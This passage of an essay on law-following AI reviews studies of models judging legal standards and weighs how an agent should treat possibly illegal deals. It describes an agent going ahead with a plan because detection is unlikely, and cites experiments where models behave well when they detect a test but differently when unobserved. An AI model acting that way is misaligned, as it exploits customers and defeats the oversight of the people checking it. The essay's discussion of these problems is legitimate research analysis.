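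All three of those models are obsolete, and the problem seems to have shrunk. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examines how models interpret the ordinary meaning of words. It finds that GPT-5 with reasoning, which is no longer a leading model either, is relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still correlate poorly with human judgment. The paper argues that judges should be wary of a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, also conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

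*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gives a different reason for doubt. It tested models on the *Bluebook*, the intricate American manual of legal citation, and argues that AI which cannot follow such formal rules has little prospect of following contested law. This inference is weak, because a ban on exploitation is hard to follow due to its vagueness, not the large number of small rules that makes citation hard. Many people who could not format a legal citation would still never cheat a customer.

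### A standard that models treat as a rule

A model can also be too consistent. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 language models for numbers that depend on a legal or social standard, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model answered each of the 25 questions about reasonable amounts 20 times.

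The models' typical answers were usually within the range of human answers, but the models' answers varied much less. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions. For example, nearly every model answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give, while people disagreed. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as a rule.

The models also tended to favour governments and companies:

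| Question | Human median | Model median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Months an employer may stop a former employee working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15 percent | 5 percent |

The models also accepted higher interest rates on loans than people did. In random pairings of a model's answer with a person's, the model's rate was higher about 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

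Some of these answers may reflect knowledge of the law. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The question asked for a "legally reasonable" amount, so there was some reason to answer with these figures. The models also had to reply without any reasoning, and newer models have since overtaken even the most recent ones tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is better evidence of models' default answers than of how well they can judge a case.

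Those defaults still matter if millions of people ask chatbots what is reasonable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may settle a disputed legal term by adopting one moral view of it and presenting the answer as fact. The people in a dispute then never learn that there was another reading, whereas a jury's disagreement would at least be visible to them.

However, human judges may be more rule-like than they appear. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research in which simple decision trees using only a few facts accurately modelled judges' bail decisions.

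### Eight mistakes in 128 criminal cases

The most recent large test, *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to real judging. It collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them for the evaluation. The models received the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives, one that applied the statute rigidly and ignored the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. A formula then measured which of the three the model's outcome was closest to.

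GPT-5.6 matched the court's judgment most often, in 120 of 128 cases (93.75 percent). Gemini 3.8 Flash matched it in 90.62 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 84.38 percent, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, in 54.69 percent.

Of GPT-5.6's eight misses, seven were closest to the rigid judgment and one to the unsupported one. Most of Qwen's 58 misses were closest to the unsupported judgment. Stronger models therefore seem less likely to invent legal grounds, and more likely to fall back on the statute's default outcome when they are wrong. Eight cases are too few to establish this for GPT-5.6 alone, but the other commercial models also erred more often towards the rigid judgment.

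These scores somewhat overstate how well the tested models judge. A model can be closest to the right judgment and still get the details wrong, and GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right sentence in only 85 percent of cases. The study treats each court's decision as correct, although another judge might have decided differently, and it did not measure how often human judges would have agreed. It also covers criminal law, where a statute defines the offence, while section 138 of the German Civil Code provides no comparable definition. But OpenAI and its rivals have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do.

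None of these experiments directly tests good morals or unconscionability. The studies of unfair contract terms come closer, but they mostly measure whether software recognises familiar clauses. The eleven Australian judges who considered Kobelt's shop credit split seven to four, so even a perfect model of those judges could only have predicted that they would disagree.

### Refuse, calculate or ask

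An agent therefore needs a policy for acts that might be illegal. Suppose a furniture chain's AI agent is considering an instalment plan that would earn 2 million. It estimates a 40 percent chance that a court would find the plan unconscionable and impose a fine of 10 million.

The agent could refuse any deal that has a real chance of being illegal. This would protect customers from bad deals, but it would also block harmless ones, including credit that some people badly need, because almost any hard bargain carries some legal risk under a vague standard. A company could also switch to a less cautious agent, unless the law required every agent to be equally careful.

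Or the agent could weigh the expected penalty. If the regulator discovers only one such plan in twenty, the calculation is:

0.40 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 200,000

The plan earns ten times as much, so the agent goes ahead. An AI henchman reasons this way, because the plan is attractive mostly for its low chance of being caught. If the agent doesn't discount the fine for the chance of escaping detection, the expected fine rises to 4 million and the agent refuses. But this correction fails where a court would only void the contract, because the company then has little to lose by trying.

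The agent could ignore penalties and refuse a plan only if it is more likely than not to be illegal. It would then approve a plan with a 40 percent chance of being illegal. If it approved a hundred different plans with the same odds, about forty would be illegal. A lower threshold would reduce that number, but the agent would also refuse more lawful plans, and the statute does not specify the right balance.

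The third possibility is to ask a person. Boeglin notes that when ChatGPT first gained the ability to act for users, it asked for permission before any consequential step. He thinks this was sensible at an early stage, but that asking will not always be possible and would eventually make an AI assistant much less useful. If an agent handles a million sales a year and 1 percent are doubtful, someone has to answer 10,000 questions. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,667 hours, roughly a full-time job. A tired reviewer may approve everything, and the reviewer often works for the company that stands to profit.

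An independent reviewer would help with that last problem, and would be worth paying for when the stakes are high. For ordinary deals, the agent can often remove the doubt by changing the deal. The dissenting judges in Kobelt's case listed several ways he could have secured repayment without emptying his customers' accounts. An agent could offer one of these without knowing how the court would have ruled on the original plan.

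Sometimes better prediction would not help because the law does not settle the question. Of Boeglin's options for such cases, looking for the moral principles behind the law fits general clauses best, because judges already develop these clauses from past decisions and constitutional values. This approach produces bad results if those principles are bad, as the German rulings of the 1930s showed. Using an ethical theory instead avoids this dependence but lets the developer choose the theory, and law-following AI was meant to avoid leaving that choice to developers.

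### Will companies build machines that only avoid liability?

Bryan Casey argued in *Amoral Machines* (2017) that companies will not spend much time on such choices, because a business that wants to maximise profit will design its robots to minimise legal liability. Casey compares these robots to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what courts might do to him. On this view, society should worry less about teaching machines ethics and more about making companies pay for the harm they cause.

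This is plausible as a prediction about companies, and the fact that landlords keep using void lease terms supports it. It is less reassuring as a way to protect people. Casey was writing largely about self-driving cars. A crash is hard to hide and the victim usually knows whom to sue, so a car that minimises liability would drive carefully. But a borrower may never notice an unfair fee, so a lending system that minimises liability could still charge one.

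Boeglin points out that legal reasoning draws on norms from outside the law, but this answers only half of Casey's argument. A machine can learn what judges consider immoral and stop just short of it. To prevent this, a developer has to give the agent a reason to comply that doesn't depend on getting caught, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

### The letter and the spirit of the law

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects that they do not say enough in their proposal about whether an AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit, and argues that both answers cause problems.

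If developers train an AI to satisfy the exact wording, it may find the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. A lender's AI agent could charge 99 percent above the market interest rate and make up the difference with overpriced insurance. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

If developers instead want the AI to follow the law's spirit, it has to work out the purpose behind each rule. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral or social reasoning, so that law alignment "collapses back into value alignment". This brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

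One reply is that an AI can identify a law's purpose without sharing or choosing it. A lender's agent can learn from parliamentary debates and court rulings that usury laws protect people in distress. Boeglin adds that the law has its own tools for interpreting what people mean, such as established principles of interpretation and implied terms. These tools leave some room for disagreement, but much less than a general instruction to do good. An agent that uses them also applies public decisions that others can criticise and change.

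The reply works less well for general clauses. Section 138 refers directly to good morals, so even a literal reading involves a moral standard. Here Hernandez Delgado is largely right, and following the law does mean following values. But these values come from published judgments, which are easier to defend than a developer's own choice of values, as long as the courts are free and reasonably decent.

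Hernandez Delgado also objects that an AI may understand the law perfectly and still not obey it. Experiments have shown models behaving well when they detect a test and differently when they infer that they are unobserved. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following AI, but Hernandez Delgado thinks they give no technical reason to expect obedience to the law to be easier to train than other values. That criticism is fair, but it is not a reason to prefer other values, since a model could fake those too.

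Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark for legal compliance, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model sees itself, and monitoring after release. A benchmark could easily include the sale of a freezer at three times its retail value to a buyer who cannot read the contract. Kobelt's shop would be much harder to mark as lawful or unlawful. There, the benchmark could instead test whether the agent notices that the law is in doubt, and whether it treats customers the same way when it believes no one will check.
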